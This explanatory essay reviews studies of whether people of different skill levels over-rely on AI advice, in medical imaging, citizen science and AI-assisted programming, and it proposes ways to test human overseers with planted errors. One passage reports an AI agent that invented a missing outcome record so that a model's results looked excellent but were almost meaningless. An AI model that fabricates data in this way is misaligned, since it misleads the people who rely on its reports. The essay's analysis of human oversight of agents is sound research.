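In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 58 players of the online game Stall Catchers, at three levels of skill, with an AI that made more mistakes. Players of the game volunteer to help Alzheimer's research by watching short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

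After 20 practice videos, the players judged 40 on their own. They then judged 40 with recommendations from a simulated AI, learning the right answer each time, and a final 40 with the AI but no feedback. The AI was right on 30 of the 40 videos in each set. Inkpen and colleagues sorted the players into three groups by their unaided scores, whereas most of the medical studies did not measure skill with a test. The results with AI come from the final stage. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

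| | Low performers | Middle performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 33 | 9 |
| Accuracy alone | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| Accuracy with AI | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| Right advice accepted | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Wrong-advice acceptance | 64% | 40% | 20% |
| Added errors (percentage points) | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Yielding rate implied by these figures | 29% | 12% | 9% |

The AI was wrong on 25% of videos. The published shares show that low, middle and high performers followed wrong advice on 16%, 10% and 5% of all videos, which means they accepted 64%, 40% and 20% of the wrong advice they received. Both gaps between neighbouring groups are statistically significant. Over-reliance was clearly worst among low performers. High performers were also better at accepting right advice, so they were not just listening to the AI less.

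Added errors are those above each group's error rate without help (49%, 32% and 12%). This assumes that the videos with wrong advice were as hard as the ones players judged alone. The assumption is needed because players saw the recommendation before they answered, so nobody knows which right answers they gave up. It is reasonable because the researchers controlled the AI's errors instead of using a real system that fails on hard cases.

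The high performers' figure of 8 points is probably too high, because the researchers grouped players by the same scores that serve as the baseline, and some players will have landed in the top group partly through luck. Scores from the practice stage can serve as a check, since players also worked without AI there and the researchers did not use those scores to group them. The low, middle and high groups scored 53%, 68% and 83% in practice. With those scores as the baseline, added errors fall steadily from 17 points in the low group to 8 in the middle group and 3 in the high group.

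The middle group also agreed with the AI slightly less often overall (67% of the time, compared with 74% for low performers and 73% for high performers). The differences were not significant, but they don't support the idea that people in the middle are generally the most willing to accept advice.

### Eleven middle performers who got worse

Another result seems to suggest the opposite, since 11 of the 33 middle performers scored lower with the AI than without it, while none of the 16 low performers did. Inkpen and colleagues conclude that AI advice helped some people whose accuracy was close to the AI's and harmed others.

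Chance could produce most of this pattern. Each score is based on only 40 videos, so the difference between a middling player's two scores has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The middle group's average rose by 6 points, but even if all 33 members had truly improved by that much, seven or eight would still have scored lower the second time. The low performers gained 16 points on average, so only about one of the 16 would have scored lower by chance. These expected numbers are not far from the observed ones, which were 11 in the middle group and none among the low performers. High performers' scores didn't change on average, so about four of those nine players should have declined too.

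Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, adds to the contrast. Some low performers were in that group because of an unlucky first score and would have improved without help, though the practice scores suggest that this added only about 2 points on average. The middle group included both lucky and unlucky players, and those who had been lucky in the unaided stage were likely to score lower afterwards.

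The players' own accounts also make it doubtful that the AI misled all 11. Six players, all middle performers, reported ignoring its recommendations, and four of them got worse. One fell from 75% to 70% and another from 60% to 55%, a difference of two videos each. If they did ignore the AI, its wrong advice can't have caused their decline, and at most they lost the chance to benefit from its right advice.

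The type of mistake the AI made seems to have mattered more than whether a player was of intermediate skill. Inkpen and colleagues gave players one of three versions of the AI, all 75% accurate. One made false alarms and missed stalls equally often, another mostly missed stalls, and the third mostly raised false alarms. Players were much better at recognising flowing vessels (75% right) than stalled ones (57%), so they could overrule a false alarm more easily than notice a missed stall. They accepted 32% of the wrong advice from the version that mostly raised false alarms and 52% from the version that mostly missed stalls.

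This made a large difference for middle performers. With the version that raised false alarms, their average accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, and only one of eight got worse. With the other two versions, 10 of 25 got worse. The groups are small, but it makes sense that whether AI helps a middle performer depends on where its mistakes fall.

### How harm can peak in the middle without a peak in yielding

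Added errors equal unaided accuracy multiplied by the yielding rate, so the middle group can lose the most right answers even if people yield steadily less often as their skill rises. The following figures are invented.

| | Unaided accuracy | Yielding rate | Added errors per wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Intermediate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Expert | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

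Intermediate users give up twice as many right answers as novices do to follow AI advice, even though novices are the most likely to defer. Novices abandon nearly every right answer they have, but they have few. Intermediate users have a fair number and often abandon them, while experts have many and keep most of them.

Under the formula, harm grows with skill as long as accuracy rises by a larger factor than the yielding rate falls. From novice to intermediate, accuracy triples while the yielding rate falls by a third, so harm doubles (3 × 2/3). From intermediate to expert, accuracy rises by a factor of about 1.6 while the yielding rate falls to a quarter of its intermediate level, so harm drops by 60%. Harm peaks in the middle only if the yielding rate falls by a smaller factor than accuracy rises at first, and by a larger factor later.

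Harm can peak below the top of the skill scale even if the yielding rate falls in a straight line as unaided accuracy rises. If *a* is unaided accuracy, the yielding rate is *y₀* − *ka*, where *y₀* is the rate for someone who never gets anything right alone and *k* is how steeply it falls. Harm is the product of accuracy and the yielding rate, *y₀a* − *ka²*, which is highest at *a* = *y₀* ÷ (2*k*). That point lies below perfect accuracy if *k* is more than half of *y₀*, which means that a perfect performer would yield less than half as often as someone with no skill.

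Guessing on a yes/no question gives 50% accuracy, so the strongest group can be at most twice as accurate as the weakest. That leaves little room for the harm from AI advice to rise and then fall as skill increases. Harm is more likely to peak in the middle group on difficult open-ended tasks, where beginners are rarely right on their own.

The available studies don't show that harm from AI advice peaks among users of intermediate skill. In Stall Catchers, middle performers were a third more accurate than low performers, but their implied rate of yielding to the AI was less than half as high, so harm was greatest among low performers. In the Swedish study of ear infections, harm appeared greatest among the most experienced doctors, but the study was too imprecise to establish this.

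### Who gains overall

By the same reasoning, the benefit of right advice is the share of answers that would have been wrong without it multiplied by the share of those that people correct. Suppose the three invented people use an AI that is right 90% of the time, and that they defer to right advice as readily as to wrong advice. The novice's accuracy then rises by 63 percentage points and the intermediate person's by 18, while the expert's falls by about 1. Wrong advice is most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one for the intermediate person, but only the expert ends up less accurate overall, because the expert had almost no mistakes for the AI to correct.

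On this account, the weakest people should usually gain most from good AI, and other studies tend to find this. In Stall Catchers, low performers improved by 16 points, middle performers by 6 and top performers not at all. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants had to find the root cause of a problem. With an AI assistant, the success rate rose from 49.5% to 84.1% among people with less education, and from 64.7% to 88.1% among people with more. The difference in gains was statistically significant, though education is only a rough stand-in for skill.

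The medical evidence is mixed. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, compares doctors with less than five years of experience, five to nine years, and ten or more. Several of its studies found that the least experienced benefited most. In one, they became about as good at detecting lung nodules as doctors with at least ten years of experience. But many of the studies had only one reader in an experience band, so an unusually good or bad reader could determine the result. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a larger study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, concludes that years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging, and experience with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited.

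The beginners in Allen and Choudhury's study are therefore unusual in doing worse with a good tool. Unlike participants in many experiments, they had reason to hold back from following its advice, because they didn't know how accurate it was and believed that a mistake would be hard to fix. Their employer could address both problems by telling them that the top suggestion is right nine times out of ten and by making wrong actions easy to undo. If beginners then accepted more advice, the middle group might no longer gain the most.

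### Experts who keep their own wrong answers

Experts gain less from AI advice, partly because they make fewer mistakes and partly because they may reject its corrections. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. They asked 22 doctors who examine the oesophagus with a camera to look for early cancer and its precursors in videos, with and without an AI system. The patients in the videos had Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer.

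Roser and colleagues report that doctors made a wrong final diagnosis despite correct AI advice in 16% of all cases. When the AI was right, experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one, which they attribute to algorithm aversion. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 68% | 71% |
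| Accuracy with AI | 75% | 74% |
| Yielding rate | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Wrong answers kept despite right advice | 113 of 183 (62%) | 41 of 57 (72%) |
| Right answers changed to wrong although the AI was right | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |

The finding that experts turned right answers into wrong ones depends on the last row, which compares five cases with six. These cases are also strange examples of aversion, because the AI agreed with the doctor's own right answer. The doctors may have judged the video differently the second time, as the Swedish doctors and students sometimes did with photographs of eardrums.

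The row above it is a better test of whether experts reject useful advice. When the AI gave them the right answer, experts kept 72% of their wrong answers and non-experts kept 62%. Allen and Choudhury would predict a difference in that direction, but this one is only about one and a half times its standard error. Experts and non-experts yielded to wrong advice at practically the same rate. The AI was right about 85% of the time, and experts gained 2 or 3 points from it, while non-experts gained 7 and finished level with them.

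The comparison has other limits. The paper gives the number of experts as four, but its counts are consistent with six experts and 16 non-experts making 47 decisions each. The non-experts had also been in practice for 10 years on average, compared with 15 for the experts. The study included no beginners, so it can't show whether doctors in the middle did better than both extremes.

Under-reliance was still much more common than over-reliance in this study. Participants did not reach the correct diagnosis despite correct advice 165 times, and they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after wrong advice 20 times. This is partly because the AI was usually right, so there were more opportunities for under-reliance.

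Counts like these can mislead, however. Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets rejected right advice in 44% of all trials and the public in 45%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. But only about half of the advice was right, so these figures would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten right recommendations. That is hard to believe of cadets who could identify most aircraft unaided. The counts probably include many trials in which people already had the right answer and kept it when the adviser agreed, which would make them weak evidence of aversion to advice.

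Experts may also lose output because they spend time checking. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. An AI agent could do nearly all the work, but the data contained no record of who had left. The agent tended to invent this record from the same information it then used for its predictions, so the results looked excellent but were almost meaningless. Ma and colleagues divided participants by self-rated data science skill into eight experts and twelve novices, with no middle group.

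Half the novices produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts' work was somewhat more valid (59% against 50% on the researchers' scale), and they understood it much better, scoring 51% against 22% on questions about what they had built. Two experts noticed the circular reasoning in the model, but no novice did. Novices therefore seem to benefit more from the agent when judged by finished work, and experts when judged by how well they can explain their results.

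Expertise didn't guarantee understanding either, since three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the whole job to three AI subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

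## What studies of AI-assisted programming show

The data scientist who handed a whole job to three AI subagents, then ran out of time to review it, delegated far more than a doctor can in a reading experiment, where the doctor accepts or rejects one suggestion about one image. A programmer can ask an agent, a system that edits files and runs commands on its own, to build an entire feature. The AI company Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). On average, each instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output.

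### How accepting code differs from accepting a diagnosis

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which ought to help people who couldn't have written it themselves. Radiologists can't test a diagnosis this way, so the argument that checking work takes the skill to do it should be weaker for programming.

Running a program only exposes the faults that somebody thinks to look for, though. Suppose an agent writes a web page that shows customers their invoices. The page displays the right invoice in every test, but it doesn't check who is asking, so any customer can read someone else's invoice by changing the invoice number in the address. A beginner would notice a crash as readily as an expert, but to notice the missing check, a person has to think about how someone might abuse the page.

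Vibe coding is the practice of building software by describing it to an AI, often without reading the result. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review named after the practice, reports that tests written by AI agents can run and pass but still be worse at catching faults than tests written by people. Users who see these tests pass can easily overestimate how sound the code is.

Delegation means handing over work, while uncritical acceptance means taking the result without a check that could have exposed a fault. A programmer can do a lot of one and little of the other, for example by handing over a week's work and then examining it closely, or by asking for only three lines and pasting them in unread. Three behaviours count as uncritical acceptance here: merging unread code into the shared version of a program, letting security faults through, and submitting code that one can't explain or debug.

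None of these proves over-reliance, because unread code may be correct, and a programmer who accepts a faulty suggestion might have made the same mistake without the assistant.

### Early experiments on security and on students

The first experiments used models that are now long out of date, so the fault rates they measured are a poor guide to current tools. Their findings about the participants are more useful.

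In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Some had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and some did not. People with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

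The harm looked much smaller in *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, a language where memory mistakes easily become security faults. Students with AI suggestions produced critical security bugs at a rate at most about 10% higher than students without them. The tasks may explain the difference. Perry and colleagues chose problems, such as encrypting a message, where the obvious solution is often insecure, whereas a shopping list program is ordinary coursework. Neither team set out to compare beginners, intermediate programmers and experts.

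Prather and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, compared stronger and weaker programmers, though all were students at an introductory level. They watched 21 students solve a programming problem with AI tools, tracked their eye movements and interviewed them. The stronger students used the AI to write code they already had in mind and ignored suggestions that didn't help. Struggling students were more easily misled and often overestimated how well they had done. Nearly everyone completed the problem, so a teacher who looked only at the finished programs would have missed the difference.

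This supports the view that the least skilled over-rely most. A later study, *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), also found that beginners struggle to understand code from a language model. But even a strong student on a first programming course is near the bottom of the profession's skill range, so the comparison covers only low levels of skill. If over-reliance peaked at intermediate skill, reliance should rise with skill across these levels, but among these few students it seems to have fallen.

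### Learning a new library with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people can debug and explain the code they submit. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full, correct solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

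The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The AI group also wasn't significantly faster at the task. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skill people most need when they oversee AI-written code. People without AI ran into more errors during the task, and Shen and Tamkin think they scored better because they fixed those errors themselves.

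This is one of the few programming experiments with a middle band of experience. People without AI did better on average in all three bands, but the bands contained 4 people with one to three years of experience, 19 with four to six and 29 with seven or more. The first band had only two people per condition, too few to learn anything about beginners. Based on the published effect size, the harm from AI would have had to differ between the other two bands by about 9 quiz points, more than twice the average harm, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

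How people used the assistant seemed to matter more. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
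| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the first and last rows delegated the same work, but those in the last row then made sure they understood what they had received, which added less than five minutes. The people who kept asking the assistant to find errors learned the least, though they must have felt that they were checking.

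The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this objection and describes other trials with mixed results. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among people who used it to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. So using AI doesn't necessarily damage people's understanding, but asking it only for answers often seems to.

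None of Shen and Tamkin's participants over-relied on the assistant in the strict sense of accepting wrong output, because its code was correct. But a programmer who has delegated everything may be unable to notice errors in later code, regardless of their years of experience.

### Does experience improve checking?

In coding sessions observed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical authorization flaw, of the same kind as in the invoice example, that more senior participants missed. A more experienced developer found other vulnerabilities by systematically questioning the AI after the code was written. The paper concludes that specific security knowledge and deliberate habits of checking mattered more than seniority. However, the first developer's catch is only anecdotal evidence.

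Experience also made little difference in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), a controlled experiment on AI-written security patches. The researchers sorted 372 answers from 93 people by the reasons they gave for their judgements, then tested 25 possible links between those reasons and experience with Java or security. Only one link remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People with minimal Java experience were unusually likely to favour patches that fixed additional problems or added security features, which sound better but leave more to check. Because the tests compared people's reasons, they don't show who accepted bad patches.

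Experienced developers look better in surveys. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, those with more years of experience reported reading AI-written code more carefully. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 non-developers, novices and professionals and also found that checking rises with experience. If over-reliance peaked among people who know a little, and we treat the novices as such people, we would expect them to check less than non-developers, but they checked more.

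This is weak evidence, because experienced developers know they are supposed to read code and may overstate how much they do. The relation in the smaller survey was also modest (a rank correlation of 0.27), and a rank correlation would not reveal a dip in the middle of the range. Only a quarter of its respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, though any programmer could say the same of code written by a colleague or by themselves.

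Feng and Yun (2026) found that novices struggle between over-reliance and cautious avoidance, while experienced developers keep control by delegating in detail. Beginners apparently can alternate between trusting AI too much and too little, so a group average could suggest appropriate reliance even if few of them rely on it appropriately. Feng and Yun also found that company policies limit developers' control over their work more than personal preferences do. Differences in AI use between junior and senior staff may therefore partly reflect what their employers allow.

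The cloud company Fastly surveyed 791 developers and found that about a third of seniors, but only 13% of juniors, said that AI had generated more than half of the code they shipped. This comparison leaves out mid-level developers. It also relies on developers' guesses about their own output and doesn't show whether they reviewed the code before shipping it.

### Who accepts more code at work

Company records avoid relying on self-report. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three field experiments in which 4,867 developers received access to GitHub Copilot at random times or in randomly chosen groups. Copilot suggests code as a person types. Microsoft, one of the three employers, also recorded how long its developers had worked there, how senior they were and how much code they had completed before the experiment. The percentages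 below are the shares of Copilot's suggestions that developers accepted.

| Microsoft developers divided by | Lower half | Upper half | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | 25.4% | 24.3% | .14 |
| Job level | 25.2% | 24.7% | .51 |
| Earlier productivity | 25.9% | 24.2% | .01 |

Less productive developers accepted slightly more of the AI's suggestions, and the differences by tenure and seniority could easily be due to chance. Even the largest gap is under two percentage points. Each comparison has only two groups, so it cannot show a peak in the middle. The median time at Microsoft was only two to four years, and somebody can join the company after 20 years of programming elsewhere.

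We also don't know which suggestions deserved acceptance. At Accenture, another of the companies, developers with Copilot built their programs much more often, but a smaller share of the builds succeeded, which may be a sign of uncritical acceptance. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting suggestions and then building the program to see whether they worked. Doing so is a reasonable way to find code that won't compile, but it is unlikely to reveal a missing security check.

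With agents, more experienced developers seem to accept more of the AI's code, not less. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the programming platform Cursor, using data on 86,665 developers. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, developers with 6.6 more years of work experience had 6% higher acceptance rates for the agent's code, even after controlling for role, sector and seniority. With automatic completion, less experienced workers accepted more, as they had at Microsoft.

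Code completions appear unprompted, so the main skill in using them is knowing when to ignore them. An agent works from instructions, so a developer who describes the job well should get better code and have good reason to accept more of it. Sarkar's data fit this explanation. Experienced developers were more likely to ask the agent for a plan before it wrote any code, and people who planned first had higher acceptance rates.

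But experience can't be the whole explanation, because designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than software engineers did. Presumably many of them couldn't judge the code and checked only whether the page looked right. A high acceptance rate can come from either giving good instructions or being unable to see what is wrong. If designers know less about programming than junior engineers, acceptance might even be high at both ends of the skill range and lowest in between.

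Sarkar also compared 24 organizations that had the agent with eight that didn't. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that merges rose by 39%, with no significant increase in the share that developers soon reversed. This is some reassurance that people weren't approving bad code. But developers only reverse changes when they notice a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The figures also cover whole organizations, so they don't show whether senior developers' merges had fewer problems than anyone else's.

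Records of who uses AI most also conflict with Fastly's survey. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. The study ran to the end of 2024, when agents were just beginning to appear. If experienced developers adopted agents more readily than automatic completion, both findings could be correct for the periods they cover.

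### Approving every step or watching for trouble

Anthropic's data on Claude Code cover a second kind of experience, time spent with the tool. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent carry out all its actions without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

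Part of the rise in interruptions is probably automatic, because people who stop approving each action can no longer stop the agent by refusing and have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could therefore rise even while people paid less attention. These people appear to have switched to watching for trouble, which would be a sensible way to manage any competent assistant, but the rise in interruptions alone doesn't show that they have.

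An interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. If an agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns, two users who each interrupt nine times would look identical in Anthropic's figures, even if one stopped eight of the bad turns and the other, interrupting mostly out of impatience, stopped only one.

The increase in automatic approval is also ambiguous. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report reposted by the Greek Courier, notes that the default settings required manual approval, so some people may have changed them simply because they had learned the product. People who dislike working with an agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the long-standing users may have been more trusting from the start.

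Requiring users to approve every step is not a reliable safeguard. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action. For a controlled test, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

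Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is what you would expect from the research on complacency. If people catch so few dangerous commands by approving each one, they give up little protection when they stop. Users push back much more on the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. A developer who challenges the plan and lets the individual steps run may be supervising more effectively than one who approves every step.

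Experienced developers do seem to work somewhat like this. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, and found that they keep control of a program's design when they use agents. Across Claude Code sessions in general, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

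The same analysis is unusual in having a proper intermediate group. A model read each session and rated the person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and each from an expert led to about 12. The number rose significantly at every step of the scale. Delegation therefore doesn't peak at intermediate skill, and if delegating more meant over-relying more, experts would over-rely the most.

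Their results suggest otherwise, since intermediate users did nearly as well as experts on the following measures and don't appear to have a special weakness for bad advice. A session counted as a "verified" success if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, while the rate for everyone from intermediate users upwards was between 28% and 33%. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for the other groups, much as the beginners in the IT support experiment released tickets they couldn't evaluate.

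This is partly circular, because the model rated expertise partly by what people asked the agent to verify and by whether they corrected it or it corrected them. Good supervision was therefore part of the definition of an expert. A conversation that went well may also have made the person look more knowledgeable. Passing tests counted as evidence of success, but code with a hidden fault can still pass them. An intermediate user who merges a working invoice page with no authorization check would count as a verified success.

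Overall, the usage data are more consistent with people changing how they supervise than with supervision collapsing. Experienced developers plan more and recover better when things go wrong, and the step-by-step approvals they abandon did little good. But neither Anthropic nor Sarkar counted the faults that long-standing users let through. Even very good programmers who have used a reliable agent for a year may have become worse at monitoring it, as people did in Bailey and Scerbo's flight simulation.

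### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested a distinct group of mid-level programmers on planted faults. Shen and Tamkin had a mid-level group, but their assistant's code was correct. Anthropic planted a dangerous command but didn't report results by experience. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) comes closer in some ways. It assigned 159 freelance developers from Upwork to the paid version of Google's Gemini, the free version or no AI, and set out to measure the separate effects of programming experience and security experience on the security of the result. But the faults are whichever ones Gemini produces, so developers who ask better questions may face fewer of them, and good prompting could be mistaken for low over-reliance or the reverse.

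An experiment that could find a peak would go roughly like this:

1. Test programmers' skill without AI and divide them into three groups by score. At each level, recruit both newcomers to agents and long-standing users, so that skill and tool experience don't rise together.
2. Give everyone the same tasks and an agent whose code contains a planted fault in a random half of them. Some faults should show up when the program runs, and others only when someone reads the code or thinks of the right test.
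3. Have comparable programmers at each level do the tasks without AI, and record their screens. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.
4. Count how often each planted fault survives into the submitted program, and subtract how often people introduce the same fault when working alone. This gives the added errors. Count, too, how often people throw out or rewrite code that was correct.
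5. Within each group, randomly assign half the agent's users to approve every action and half to let it run and interrupt when they see fit.

The last step would show whether moving from approving the agent's actions to watching them does any harm, and to whom. The comparison in the fourth step matters because a programmer can't write a whole feature, see the agent's version and then write it again, the way a doctor can judge a photograph of an eardrum, see the AI's answer and then judge it again.

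Such an experiment needn't be enormous. Suppose that the middle group leaves 50% of planted faults in place and the groups on either side leave 35%. If each programmer meets eight faults, and results from the same person are moderately correlated (0.2), about 67 agent users per group (200 in all) would give at least an 80% chance of detecting both differences. People working without AI would be additional. With one fault per person, the experiment would need about 670 agent users in all. Anthropic had 1,053 testers, so it could have looked for a peak of this size in who approves a dangerous command by giving them a skill test at the start of its study.

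## What the evidence implies for choosing overseers

An employer who needs someone to check a model's outputs can, without waiting for that experiment, test whether each candidate can tell the model's wrong outputs from its right ones on the work they will oversee. Even if over-reliance did peak at intermediate skill, the peak would describe group averages, and people within a group differ a lot, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment did.

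### Telling errors apart and being willing to object

Signal detection theory describes how people look for something uncertain, such as a tumour on a scan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies it to people who monitor AI systems. Suppose that every output arouses some suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Discrimination is how far apart right and wrong outputs are in the overseer's eyes, and the threshold is how much suspicion it takes before the overseer objects. The usual measures are

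d′ = z(share of wrong outputs caught) − z(share of right outputs objected to)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong outputs caught) + z(share of right outputs objected to)]

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1). Someone who objects to right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. A high c means that the overseer rarely objects.

Take two invented overseers, Carla and Dev, who each check 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

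| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 880 | 880 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Right outputs objected to | 40 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A manager who looks only at acceptance rates won't see that Dev lets through 70 errors and Carla only 20, because their rates are the same. Telling Dev to be more suspicious won't close the gap, because with his current ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, he could catch 80 errors only by also objecting to about 480 right outputs.

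How readily an overseer should object depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless objection. If a missed error is 20 times as bad, Carla does best by objecting to 94% of wrong outputs and 17% of right ones. Dev does best by objecting to 92% of wrong outputs and 75% of right ones. That would be fairly safe, but his employer would get little use out of the model.

Some apparent effects of expertise are differences in the threshold for rejecting the AI's advice. In the experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues, trained tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than non-tutors did, but they also got more answers wrong when the AI was right. If each group's pooled rates are treated as one person's, d′ is about 0.39 for both groups, so the tutors rejected the AI's verdicts more often but were no better at telling which ones were wrong.

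*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that the standard measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't reveal such shifts. Its results suggest that the form of help also matters, because people kept roughly the threshold they had without AI when the system helped them weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer.

### Job titles, certificates and tests

Job titles and years of service are the easiest way to judge how well someone can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They rule out people with no training but are otherwise unreliable. In the Swedish study of ear infections, students diagnosed more photographs correctly than doctors in their first five years of practice did.

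Certificates in AI literacy mostly show what people know, or think they know, about AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which measured performance. The paper also points out that knowing that models invent facts is different from catching an invented fact in one's own work under time pressure. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. Training in AI is not enough by itself, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Certified training may help overseers know where to look for errors, provided they can also recognise them.

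Testing people on the task without AI gives better evidence. By the same formula, d′ in the Stall Catchers results rises from 0.4 among low performers to 1.0 among middle performers and 2.2 among top performers. But Peh and colleagues also cite Riedl and Weidmann, who found that ability with AI is a distinct trait from ability alone. And a test without AI can't show whether people will use their ability once they see the AI's answer. Some of the students who supervised the simulated space capsule checked everything they needed to and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

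That leaves testing people on the oversight itself, with errors that the employer has planted.

### Planting errors

Many airports already test their baggage screeners with planted items. Software inserts pictures of weapons and other banned items into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Hofer and Schwaninger, two psychologists at the University of Zurich, discuss how to measure screeners' performance for certification and other purposes. Many employers use the hit rate, the share of planted items that a screener finds, though measures from signal detection theory have become more common. A screener who stops every bag would have a perfect hit rate, so the hit rate alone is not enough. Someone who tests overseers of AI should therefore include correct outputs and count how many of them each candidate rejects.

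*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling a lot of data before judging any one person. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If an overseer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. The paper also recommends using a large library of items that represent what screeners need to find, and paying attention to what makes an image hard, such as an awkward viewpoint or a cluttered bag. For AI outputs, the equivalent would be planting errors like the ones the model makes, some of them in long, otherwise excellent answers.

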